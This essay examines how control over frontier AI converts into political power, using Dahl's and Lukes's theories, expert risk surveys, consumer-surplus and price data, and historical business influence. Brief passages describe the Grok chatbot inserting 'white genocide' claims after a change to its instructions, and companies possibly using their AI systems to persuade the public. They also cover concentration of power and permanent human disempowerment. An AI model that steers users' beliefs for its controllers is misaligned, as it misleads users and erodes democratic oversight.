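# How control over AI systems shifts political power, and whether the results are good, neutral or bad

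## Who controls advanced AI and what counts as political power

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text, images and other data, and can write, program, analyse evidence and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Frontier models are the most capable of these systems at any given time. Training one takes so much money and computing power that only a few organisations attempt it, nearly all in the United States and China. Businesses, government departments, armies and roughly a billion individuals now use these models. Whoever decides how the models behave and who may use them controls something that other people want and some now need.

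People disagree about where control over advanced AI will lead. Some expect competition to spread the benefits widely, whatever the developers intend. Others expect AI companies to lobby and donate as oil companies and banks do, with similar results. Some people, including several heads of AI companies, think the influence will do good if responsible developers hold it. Others fear extreme power concentration, in which a very small group makes all the important decisions about the future and nobody can restrain it. These people disagree partly about the facts and partly about what words mean, especially "power".

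### The controllers

A controller is anyone who can decide what an AI system learns to do, who may use it, or whether it runs. Developers, meaning the companies and state bodies that train the models, make most of these choices. According to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a study of global AI governance, states can regulate markets, restrict strategic inputs and impose costs, but private firms largely decide what gets built, how quickly, with what safeguards and when it is released.

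A developer makes those choices throughout a model's life. During training, its staff pick the data, write down how the model should behave and reward the answers that fit. Executives then decide when to release it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that after the developer Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would pace training and deployment itself and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". The promise is reassuring, and in making it Amodei also stated that these decisions belong to the company. The developer also sets prices and decides which requests the model will refuse and which customers to turn away. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that a developer can use its terms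 of service to permit or forbid whole kinds of research, or to suspend an account.

A developer can also give up much of this control by publishing a model's trained parameters, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone with enough hardware can then run a copy and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Boards and large investors also have power over executives, but an investor's share of the votes may not match their share of the company. Anthropic's seven founders own about 10% of the company, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), but control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on key matters, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Suppliers of chips and computing decide how much capacity a developer gets and on what terms, and they are often investors too. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia,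 AMD, Broadcom and Amazon all took part in a $26 billion private sale of Anthropic shares, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Marciniak warns that a customer who can choose among several models may still depend on a single underlying cloud company or chip maker.

Governments also control AI, but unevenly. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, though its policy can change with an election. One administration wrote a broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, and the next declined to enforce it. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes how China's Communist Party sets long-term strategy and steers private companies towards it. The United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Almost every other state rents access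 through foreign cloud services, so its supply depends on decisions by foreign companies and governments.

### How large the leading companies are

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable, because a company must disclose its finances before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that it took in $33.2 billion in the nine months to the end of September 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. The share sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the company's outstanding shares were worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of the first day's trading. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought in at least $100,000 for Anthropic over a year, according to the company's filing, which is covered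 in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that the same filing gives a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. That figure is misleading on its own because most of it is an accounting entry for bonds that investors can convert into shares. The bonds rose in value as the company did. The operating loss, which is closer to how much more the business spent on its operations than it earned, was $693 million.

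OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still privately held, and much of what the public knows about its finances comes from anonymous sources. One source put its third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, compared with the roughly $17 billion Anthropic reported, though the two companies calculate revenue differently and OpenAI declined to comment (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Unnamed sources also put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times (*OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, 2026). That figure is partly a forecast, because it adds a yearly projection of recent usage to subscription income. OpenAI told investors that about 100 million customers pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to press accounts cited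 by PYMNTS (*OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, 2026). This implies about 1.2 billion weekly users.

AI companies' planned spending is far larger than their revenue. Anthropic has committed more than $500 billion to six computing partners over a decade, and according to its own filing, many parts of these contracts cannot be cancelled or must be paid regardless of use. The Journal's report puts OpenAI's computing commitments at around $750 billion by the end of the decade, without giving a source. Segal compares the US government's $3.3 billion for non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of American private investment in AI in 2024. Large commitments do not prove that a company has great power, because a company that must find hundreds of billions of dollars also depends heavily on its lenders and customers.

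### What counts as political power

The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the best-known definition of power in a 1957 article, "The Concept of Power": A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. He proposed measuring it as p1 − p2, where p1 is the probability that B acts as A wishes when A intervenes, and p2 is the probability that B does so when A does not. Suppose a legislator would vote for a tax break with probability 0.4, but with probability 0.7 once a company threatens to build its data centre elsewhere. The company's power over that vote is 0.3. Its power over the same legislator's vote on abortion may be zero, which is why Dahl wanted every claim about power to specify its scope. The formula also guards against the common mistake of treating spending as proof of power, since a company that spends a fortune backing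 candidates who would have won anyway has shown no power over the result.

Dahl's method works best for visible disputes with a winner. The British theorist Steven Lukes, in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), called this the first of three dimensions of power. An AI example is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk while American forces were using Anthropic's model Claude in operations in Iran. Segal calls the label an apparent bid to punish the company. Applying Dahl's test means identifying what each side did that it would not have done without pressure from the other.

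Lukes's second dimension of power, which he took from Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, is control of the agenda, which can keep a question from ever coming to a decision. His favourite example was Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a clean-air law in 1949. Gary, where nearly everything depended on U.S. Steel, waited until 1962, and the company hardly had to lobby because local politicians could guess what it might do. Political scientists call this structural power, the influence a company has without asking for anything because others depend on its investment or services. AI developers could gain something similar by writing the technical and safety standards for their own industry. Segal expects that such standards could pre-empt or constrain regulation, in which case a legislature might never consider the alternatives.

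The third dimension of power is shaping what people want. Lukes argued that this is the most effective kind of power, and that it keeps observable conflict from arising. In 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, brought claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use methods for steering models, treats this as deliberate retuning to fit the owner's political agenda, while xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. On either account, somebody with access changed what many people read. It is much harder to establish whether this changed what any of them wanted, and that difficulty is the standing objection to Lukes. Showing that power has shaped a person's wants requires some idea of what the person would have wanted otherwise, and observers can easily substitute their own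 preferences.

Control over AI is different from political influence. An engineer who can shut down a data centre may have no political influence, and a campaigner can sway a parliament without controlling any AI system. Control becomes political power when its use, or the fear of its use, changes collective decisions, agendas or what people want.

Power can also be accountable or unaccountable. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish answerability from accountability. A company that publishes its reasons for releasing a model is answerable, but it is accountable only if a bad explanation can lead to correction, remedy or a penalty. By that standard, they find the present arrangement inadequate: companies build and decide, outside evaluators can examine and warn but cannot stop anything, and governments can regulate only within their borders. Marciniak's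 test concerns the people affected by private decisions, and company size alone is not one of its conditions. Under this test, private decisions come closest to unaccountable rule when four conditions coincide: people need the service, they cannot easily replace the provider, they cannot see how it decides, and they have no effective way to get a decision reviewed.

### From control to power

Four channels lead from control of AI to political power.

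- Money. Developers and their investors can pay for lobbying, campaigns and advertising, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, expects them to use it against limits on development.
- Dependence of governments. A state that runs its offices or its army on a company's models has reason to avoid a fight with that company, and Segal thinks firms could cut weaker states off from models or computing in a dispute over tax or regulation.
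- Influence on beliefs. People increasingly ask AI systems for information and advice, so a developer can affect opinion through the answers; *The Closing Window* adds that companies may turn their own systems to persuading the public that development should continue.
- Less need for other people. Rulers and employers have always needed workers, soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who could therefore bargain or refuse. If AI does their work, the refusal loses its force, an argument that Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, take from Jan Kulveit and his co-authors.

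The first two channels are old, and evidence from other industries applies directly to them. The last has no close precedent, because machines have often replaced particular kinds of labour but never enough for a government to do without the cooperation of most of its people.

### Two yardsticks and their baselines

Whether these shifts in power are good, neutral or bad depends on what one measures. One measure is living standards, meaning the real income, health and free time of a typical household. The other is how far ordinary people can change collective decisions by voting, organising, striking, going to court or taking their business elsewhere.

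Living standards and political say both need a baseline, and the natural one is late 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT and these systems came into wide use. Incomes were already rising in many countries, so the comparison for living standards must also allow for how much they would have risen had the earlier trend continued. The baseline for political say is politics as it stood in 2022, when rich donors and large companies already had more influence than most voters. Someone who compares against an ideal democracy instead will find problems everywhere and blame AI for many that existed before it.

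| What happens | Living standards | Ordinary people's say | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains spread and institutions hold | Up | Same or up | Positive |
| People grow richer while a few decide | Up | Down | Positive on one yardstick, negative on the other |
| AI companies become one more lobby | Little change | Little change | Neutral, because little has changed |
| AI executives displace an older elite | Little change | Little change | Neutral for most people, under different rulers |
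| Wages fall but voters can still respond | Down | Same | Negative, with a remedy available |
| Wages fall and a few decide | Down | Down | Negative |

A single scale would hide the outcome in the second row. Marciniak, who reviewed studies of data centres, automation and collective bargaining, concludes that benefits may spread widely while decision-making power and economic returns stay concentrated. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an extreme case, permanent human disempowerment, which it defines as the lasting loss of meaningful influence over civilization's direction, with no realistic way to restore it. Material prosperity might continue even then, according to the paper, and handing tasks to machines does not count as disempowerment as long as people keep the means to take the tasks back.

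Losing their political say can eventually put people's prosperity at risk, so the loss matters even though most people may care mainly about comfort and few may make much use of their say now. People without a say keep their prosperity only as long as those who control AI allow it, and they can't defend it if the controllers change their minds or die and are replaced by worse ones. The case of a controller who stays generous forever is harder. Someone who values only welfare will see no loss there. The republican tradition in political theory, which *Digital Domination* (2025) applies to AI, does see a loss, because it holds that a person is unfree whenever someone else can interfere in their life at will, even if that never happens. Economic data can't settle this disagreement, which is a good reason to report effects on prosperity and on political say separately.

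### How experts rank the risk

The largest recent comparison of AI risks ranks the concentration of power near the top. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm included, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or worldwide democratic collapse. Except when naming their top concerns, participants rated only risks in their own fields, so 34 to 163 people rated each one.

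Power centralization came fourth, with a mean severity of 3.47. The three risks above it (dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks) all scored 3.49, so the exact order means little. The experts gave power centralization an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies carry on as they are, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.1% to 24.8%. When all the participants chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5% included it, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

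These numbers reflect informed worry and should not be read as frequencies. The participants study AI risk for a living, some of them volunteered, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that power centralization has no historical base rate to check their estimates against. The category's full title is also "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", so an expert who feared rule by a few and an expert who feared only a widening income gap would have rated the same item, and the 18% cannot be divided between the two yardsticks.

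The experts also judged each risk on the assumption that governments and companies make practical, affordable efforts to reduce it. The estimated chance of catastrophe then fell from about 17% to 7% for competition between developers, but only to 11% for power centralization. One participant explained this by saying that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, and that technical measures alone can do little to reverse a self-reinforcing advantage.

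## The view that markets will spread the benefits

Many economists doubt that developers will capture most of the benefits of AI, because inventors have usually kept very little of the value of their inventions. Buyers of cheap electric light, antibiotics and computers collectively gained far more from them than the inventors and their shareholders did.

People who expect AI to follow the same course describe five ways the gains could reach the public: lower prices, higher wages, taxes, share ownership and gifts. Most of their argument doesn't require the controllers of AI to be generous or wise. A developer that only wants money still has to sell something people want, and if it charges much more than its costs, a rival can take its customers.

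### How much innovators keep

In the best-known estimate, the Yale economist William Nordhaus concluded that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created. "Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy" (2004) covers American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are the profits above a normal return that a firm earns by doing something new.

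Nordhaus couldn't observe these profits directly, so he built a model. In it, an innovation lowers costs and the innovator at first keeps part of the saving, but that part shrinks as rivals copy the idea. From the historical relationship between productivity and profits, he estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the saving at the start, and he judged that they lost about a fifth of what remained each year. A simplified calculation shows how those two numbers lead to 2.2%. If an innovation saves $1 a year forever and people discount future money at a rate r, the whole saving is worth 1/r today. The innovator's part is worth a/(r + d), where a is the share kept at first and d is the rate at which it shrinks, so the innovator's share of the total is a × r/(r + d). With a = 0.07, d = 0.20 and r = 0.09, that comes to 2.2%.

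*Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators kept only a tiny fraction of the benefits. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) cites his work for a figure of around 3%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

AI may not resemble the average innovation of the last century. Nordhaus's data stop before Google and Facebook became giants, and his formula is sensitive to how fast rivals catch up. If a developer kept 30% of the saving at first and lost only 5% of its advantage each year, its share would be about 19%. Anyone who applies the 2.2% figure to AI assumes that rivals will copy AI developers about as quickly as they copied earlier innovators.

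### Who gains at a given price

Suppose fifty million people each value an AI service at $100 a month. If the price is $20, each user gets $80 of value beyond what they pay, which economists call consumer surplus. Together, users keep $4 billion of value a month and the company takes in $1 billion. If the price is $80 and everybody stays, the service is just as useful, but users keep $1 billion and the company takes in $4 billion.

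Competition determines how the value of a service is divided between the company and its users. If serving each user costs $15 a month, a company charging $80 makes $65 on each of them, and a rival can offer the same service for $60 and still make a profit. Another can then charge $40, and the price moves towards $15. The price stays at $80 if there is no rival, or if customers find it too much trouble to move their files and habits elsewhere. Users also differ in how much they value a service, so a high price drives some of them away, and neither they nor the company gets the value their use would have created.

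### What users gain now

Most people use chatbots without paying, so spending is a poor measure of what the tools are worth to them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for a month in return for a sum of money. They ran the survey in July 2025 and March 2026, and had 1,491 and 1,908 usable responses. Each person received one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, and could accept or refuse it without having to name a price. The share of people who refuse each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve, up to $500, is the average value per user.

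In 2026 that average was $124.50 a month, up from $98 the year before. Multiplying the 2026 figure by about 115 million adult users and twelve months gives a US consumer surplus of $172 billion a year, compared with $116 billion in 2025. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson of $97 billion for 2024, which also used $98 a month but only 82 million users. In an extract on Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), they compare that $97 billion with roughly $7 billion of US revenue from generative AI at OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google.

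The totals could be too low, because 12% of respondents in the survey refused even $500 and the calculation ignores any value above that. They could also be too high, because nobody had to give anything up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think such errors probably affected both surveys alike, which would make the increase more reliable than the totals themselves.

The average also doesn't show how widely users differ in the value they place on these tools. The median in 2026 was only about $11 a month, so half of all users would have given up every chatbot for about that much or less. (For 2025 the paper gives the median as $3.39 in one place and $2.27 in another.) The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* attributes the gap between mean and median to a small number of users who get far more value than the rest. They are mainly people who use AI often, and are not especially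 rich. Income was only weakly associated with how much people valued the tools, and the researchers found no clear relationship with a college education.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the surplus with an estimated $14.2 billion of worldwide consumer revenue in 2025 and conclude that consumers capture most of the gains. The comparison favours their conclusion because it leaves out what businesses pay. Anthropic, which sells heavily to businesses, took in more than twice the $14.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and businesses pass some of the cost on to households through the prices of other goods. The researchers say their account of welfare is incomplete because it omits harms such as compulsive use and lost expertise. A worker who loses a job paying $4,000 a month is still much worse off, even with a free chatbot worth $124.50.

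### What has happened to prices

Developers usually charge businesses by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measured how quickly the token price of reaching a given score on six standard tests fell. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores Epoch examined, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and scored 33% on the science questions. Phi 4, a small model released in December 2024, cost 12 cents per million tokens and scored 53%. Epoch cautioned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

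A lower price per token doesn't always mean a lower bill. Suppose an older model answers a question with 2,000 tokens at $10 per million, which costs 2 cents. A newer one charges only $2 per million but writes 30,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning before answering, which costs 6 cents. The price per token is 80% lower, but the task costs three times as much. Epoch AI adds that the harder tasks newer models can handle often take more steps, so customers pay for more text.

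*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) deals with this problem by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it used to complete a test. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year among the models offering the best value. The programming estimate is much less certain than the others because it rests on only 19 models. Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year because they were larger and reasoned at greater length.

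*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures how much prices fell across all the text and programming models on sale, not only the cheapest model at each capability level. Zhu used test scores to estimate each model's capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at equal capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. List prices rose slightly on average, so the whole fall came from newer models offering more for similar money. Some models may have been trained on test questions, which would make progress look faster than it was. When Zhu removed the suspect tests, the main estimate dropped to about 29% a year, and its interval included no fall at all.

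| Estimate | What it compares | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Token price of reaching a fixed score | Up to early 2025 | Down 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a test at a fixed score, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | Down 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a test with the most capable models | April 2024 to November 2025 | Up 3-fold to 18-fold |
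| Zhu | Token price across models on sale, at equal capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | Down about 40% |

Researchers disagree about how the cost of completing a task with AI is changing. David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI announced in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, the same rate that Emberson and Roodman estimated for the cost of completing tasks. Zhu could not establish that the cost per task was falling, but had token counts for only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's list of the cheapest, so this does not refute their estimate. For a business, how the cost of AI compares with wages may matter more. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calculates that the best models cost roughly 3% as much as a person on the longest tasks they can complete half the time. That proportion has not risen as the tasks have become longer.

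Epoch AI reads falling prices as a sign of a more competitive market, but prices can also fall because the technology improves. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the two effects using open-weight models. Anyone can run these models, so sellers can charge little more than the cost of computing, and falling prices for them mostly reflect better technology. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the researchers attributed about a 3-fold fall in price each year to better algorithms. Prices for closed models fell somewhat faster, which they took as a sign that competition was reducing profit margins, though this mattered less than the algorithms. Hardware also contributed, with AI chip performance per dollar growing 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

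### Wages and taxes

AI raises wages when it complements workers, making their own contribution more valuable. Suppose AI lets an accountant serve thirty clients instead of twenty. If lower fees bring in many new clients, firms will compete to hire accountants and their pay should rise. If the number of clients stays the same, the firm needs a third fewer accountants, and those who remain have less bargaining power. The effect on wages therefore depends on how much demand grows as the price falls.

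Experiments have shown that AI can raise workers' output, which is the first half of this mechanism. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour, with the largest gains among less experienced workers. Higher output is necessary for higher pay but doesn't guarantee it, because the employer may keep the gain. Among the AI users in the 2026 survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 20% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would automate their job. If the labour share (the part of national income paid for work) falls a long way, wages will spread less of the benefit and more will depend on the other channels.

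Taxes could move some of the gains to people who neither work with AI nor own any part of it. Governments tax company profits, the salaries and share awards of staff, and the gains of investors who sell. An American company with $10 billion of taxable profit owes $2.1 billion at the federal rate of 21%. But so far, developers spend most of what they earn. Anthropic made an operating loss in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter, it spent nearly $10 billion of its roughly $17 billion in revenue on computing and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Some of that spending becomes profit for its suppliers, which governments can tax.

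Tax is also the channel most exposed to political power, because only a legislature can make a company pay it, whereas competition can force a company to cut prices without legislation. If developers gain enough influence to keep their taxes low, they can stop benefits from spreading through tax even while prices keep falling.

### Shares and gifts

A public listing lets people outside the AI industry own part of it. Until November 2026, few investors other than staff, private funds and large companies could buy shares in Anthropic. Now anyone with a brokerage account can, and pension and index funds can hold the shares for millions of savers.

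How widely this spreads wealth depends on who already has savings. About 58% of American families owned shares in 2022, directly or through funds and retirement accounts, according to the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances. But the richest tenth of households hold close to nine-tenths of the value. Suppose a family has $10,000 in a fund with 2% of its money in Anthropic. If the company doubled from its first-day value of about $1.3 trillion, the family would gain $200. The seven founders, who together own about 10%, would gain around $19 billion each on average. Early investors had already made the largest percentage gains before the public could buy shares. Public wealth funds and commitments by developers to share windfall profits would reach people without savings, but ordinary trading doesn't produce either.

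Share ownership spreads income much more readily than it spreads control. Anthropic's founders kept a majority of the votes on key matters, so they could outvote the other shareholders on those matters even if every pension fund in the world bought the stock.

Philanthropy would return part of the founders' fortunes to the public. Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company promised to match. At the first-day valuation, the founders' pledge comes to about $104 billion, more than the endowment of the Gates Foundation. In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by wealthy people to give away more than half of their fortunes. The pledge is a moral commitment that no court would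 enforce.

Gifts on this scale could greatly improve health and incomes in poor countries. They do less to spread political power, because the donor decides which problems to fund, such as malaria nets, AI safety research or policy institutes. The same is true of gifts from the OpenAI Foundation, the charity with a large stake in OpenAI. A founder who gives away $15 billion may have more influence over public policy than one who leaves the money in shares.

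### Will competition last?

The argument from prices depends on competition, and sceptics think today's prices may last only until customers are dependent. O'Reilly (2024), in *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money*, compares AI developers with Amazon, Google and Facebook. He argues that all three served users well while they were growing, then changed their algorithms to collect rents. A rent is profit above what a competitive market would allow, earned by controlling something scarce. Amazon controlled access to a mass of shoppers who trusted its search results.

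O'Reilly and his colleagues found that shoppers kept clicking on products at the top of the page after advertisements took those places. The products in the most-clicked advertisements cost on average 17% more than the ordinary results and ranked 33% lower under Amazon's own algorithm, which considers quality, price and popularity. Amazon replied that the research overstated limited data, that it marks every advertisement as sponsored, and that many of its advertising services don't appear in its store.

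A chatbot could give its owner the same opportunity. When someone asks for a hotel or a loan and gets one recommendation instead of a page of results, it would be harder to notice that a company had paid to be recommended. The subscription could stay at $20 while the advice got worse, and a price index based on test scores would not show the decline.

O'Reilly accepts that some rents are deserved, because the hope of temporary high profits leads companies to innovate. Defenders of the market view add that users can switch more easily between chatbots than between online shops with millions of sellers. The surveys partly support them. People wanted $124.50 to give up *all* AI tools, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and the typical respondent already used two products. If the products are close substitutes,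 a company that raised its price sharply would lose many customers, however much people value AI in general.

Open-weight models limit prices too. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025 these models offered the best value on the science test at low and medium cost. Closed models were still the most accurate, so customers who need the highest accuracy have fewer sellers to choose from. Zhu found no fall in quality-adjusted prices between January and July 2026. The central estimate was a rise of about 5%, though the interval runs from a fall of 17% to a rise of 32%. This could be an early sign of weaker competition, but a gap between major releases could produce the same result. These seven months of prices will matter less than how long any developer can stay ahead of its rivals.

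As remedies, O'Reilly proposes rules that would make it easier to switch between services and require companies to disclose how they make money from their algorithms. These would strengthen the market's own defences, but only if a government is willing to impose them.

### Countries without AI companies

Most countries would receive the gains through fewer channels. Users in Kenya or Peru can benefit from a cheap chatbot, but the developer's profits, its best-paid jobs and most of the tax it pays are in the United States or China. Few people in poorer countries own foreign shares. For those countries, the market case depends mainly on low prices and on what local businesses can do with the tools. Even a low price can exclude people. A $20 monthly subscription takes 0.4% of a monthly income of $5,000, but 10% of a monthly income of $200.

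Earlier digital products give some grounds for optimism. Collis concludes in slides from a talk that digitization reduces inequality in welfare between countries. A free map or messaging service is the same product in Lagos as in London, and its value can be a larger share of a small income than of a large one. Free chatbots and open-weight models could have a similar effect, and Gundlach and colleagues put the open models only a few months to a year behind the best closed ones.

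That delay is harmless for someone who wants medical information or help with homework, but it matters much more when the user is competing with somebody else. A law firm, an exporter or an army gains little from last year's model if its rival has this year's. The price of running the best models has also been rising.

### A consumer's gain is not a vote

Even if users keep nearly all the value of AI, they may have no say in how those who control it use their influence. The company described earlier, with fifty million users paying $20 a month, might want a licensing rule that would keep rivals out and let it charge $30. Each user would lose $120 a year, too little for most people to organise over. The company would gain $6 billion a year and could sensibly spend hundreds of millions of dollars to get the rule. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that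 small groups with a lot at stake tend to organise better than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

Defenders of markets reply that customers have influence when they can leave. If a chatbot starts promoting its owner's politics and users move to another, the owner loses money without anyone having to win an election. This works best for paying customers with a good alternative. About three-quarters of the AI users surveyed in 2026 had no paid subscription to cancel, although a company hoping to show them advertising or sell them an upgrade would still have a reason to keep them. Large businesses have far more of this influence than individuals, and people who don't use AI have none, even if its owners' political choices affect them.

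Competition may also restrain political influence more directly, since a company that earns little above its costs has little to spend on politics. But the size of the gains matters as well as how they are divided. If AI eventually added $10 trillion a year to the world economy and innovators kept only Nordhaus's 2.2%, the public would receive $9.78 trillion, or roughly $1,200 per person, which would greatly improve living standards. The innovators would still have $220 billion a year, and if a handful of companies shared it, they could spend more on politics than any industry has before.

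## The view that this is ordinary business influence

Big companies had political influence long before AI. In the nineteenth century, American railways gave legislators free travel passes. Standard Oil paid senators, and AT&T was so useful to the armed forces that the Pentagon defended it in antitrust cases. Although each of them looked too strong to govern at some point, Congress began to regulate railway rates in 1887, the Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, and AT&T's telephone monopoly ended in 1984.

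People who hold the neutral view expect AI companies to follow the same path. The companies will lobby, donate, threaten to build their data centres elsewhere and get much of what they want, until courts, regulators, rivals and voters reduce their influence. Ordinary people will then have about as much political influence as they had in 2022. People can hold this view without believing that AI companies are weak or kind, but they must believe that institutions will have enough time to respond, which is why much of the argument is about speed.

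### Invention, application and diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the best-known argument for a slow transition. In the paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI "normal" because they class it with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but remained tools that people controlled. They divide technical change into invention, which produces new methods; innovation, which turns the methods into usable applications; and diffusion, which spreads the applications through society. Narayanan's slides of the same title use programming as an example. The large language model is the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and diffusion starts when individuals use the editor to make simple apps.

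Fast progress at one stage doesn't guarantee fast progress at the next. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Diffusion is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's own tests, then missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little help when the doctor hasn't yet spotted the infection.

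Instant access doesn't remove these delays. Almost a year after OpenAI first offered a "thinking" model, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Slow diffusion gives governments time to see harm and act on it. Narayanan and Kapoor point to steamboats, mining, meatpacking and aviation, where companies competed by cutting corners on safety until regulation made them bear the cost. They admit that social media went differently, partly because it is much harder to trace a social harm to a news feed than a crash to an aircraft. Political influence is closer to the social media case, since it is hard to show that influence stopped a law from passing.

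The two researchers list concentration of power, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding among the risks that matter more if AI is a normal technology, because people and organisations will use it to pursue their own interests. They don't claim that the political results will be neutral. People who hold the neutral view accept the researchers' account of how fast AI will bring change, and also assume that institutions will use the time well.

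### How far AI has spread

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of American businesses using AI at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. Between 20% and 23% expected to use it within six months.

The trend is harder to judge than the level because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It stopped asking whether firms used AI to produce goods or services and began asking about any business function. Under the old question, the share of firms using AI grew by 68%, or 3.9 percentage points, in a year, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), which implies a rise from about 5.7% to 9.6%. The share was about 18% by the end of 2025, but Poleg, in *Old/New*, a dashboard of economic data, attributes the jump to the new wording. If adoption kept rising by four points a year from 18%, half of all firms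 would use AI by the end of 2033. That date is only a rough guide, because new technologies often spread faster midway through their adoption.

Other measures are much higher. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) found that 46.6% of businesses were using AI, based on their spending. Ramp sells payment cards and software to businesses, and its customers may not resemble firms in general. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey of individuals in which about 41% reported using generative AI for work. The lower Census figure could still be right, because it counts every firm equally, whatever its size. About a fifth of the smallest firms used AI in August 2026, compared with more than a third of the largest, according to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*.

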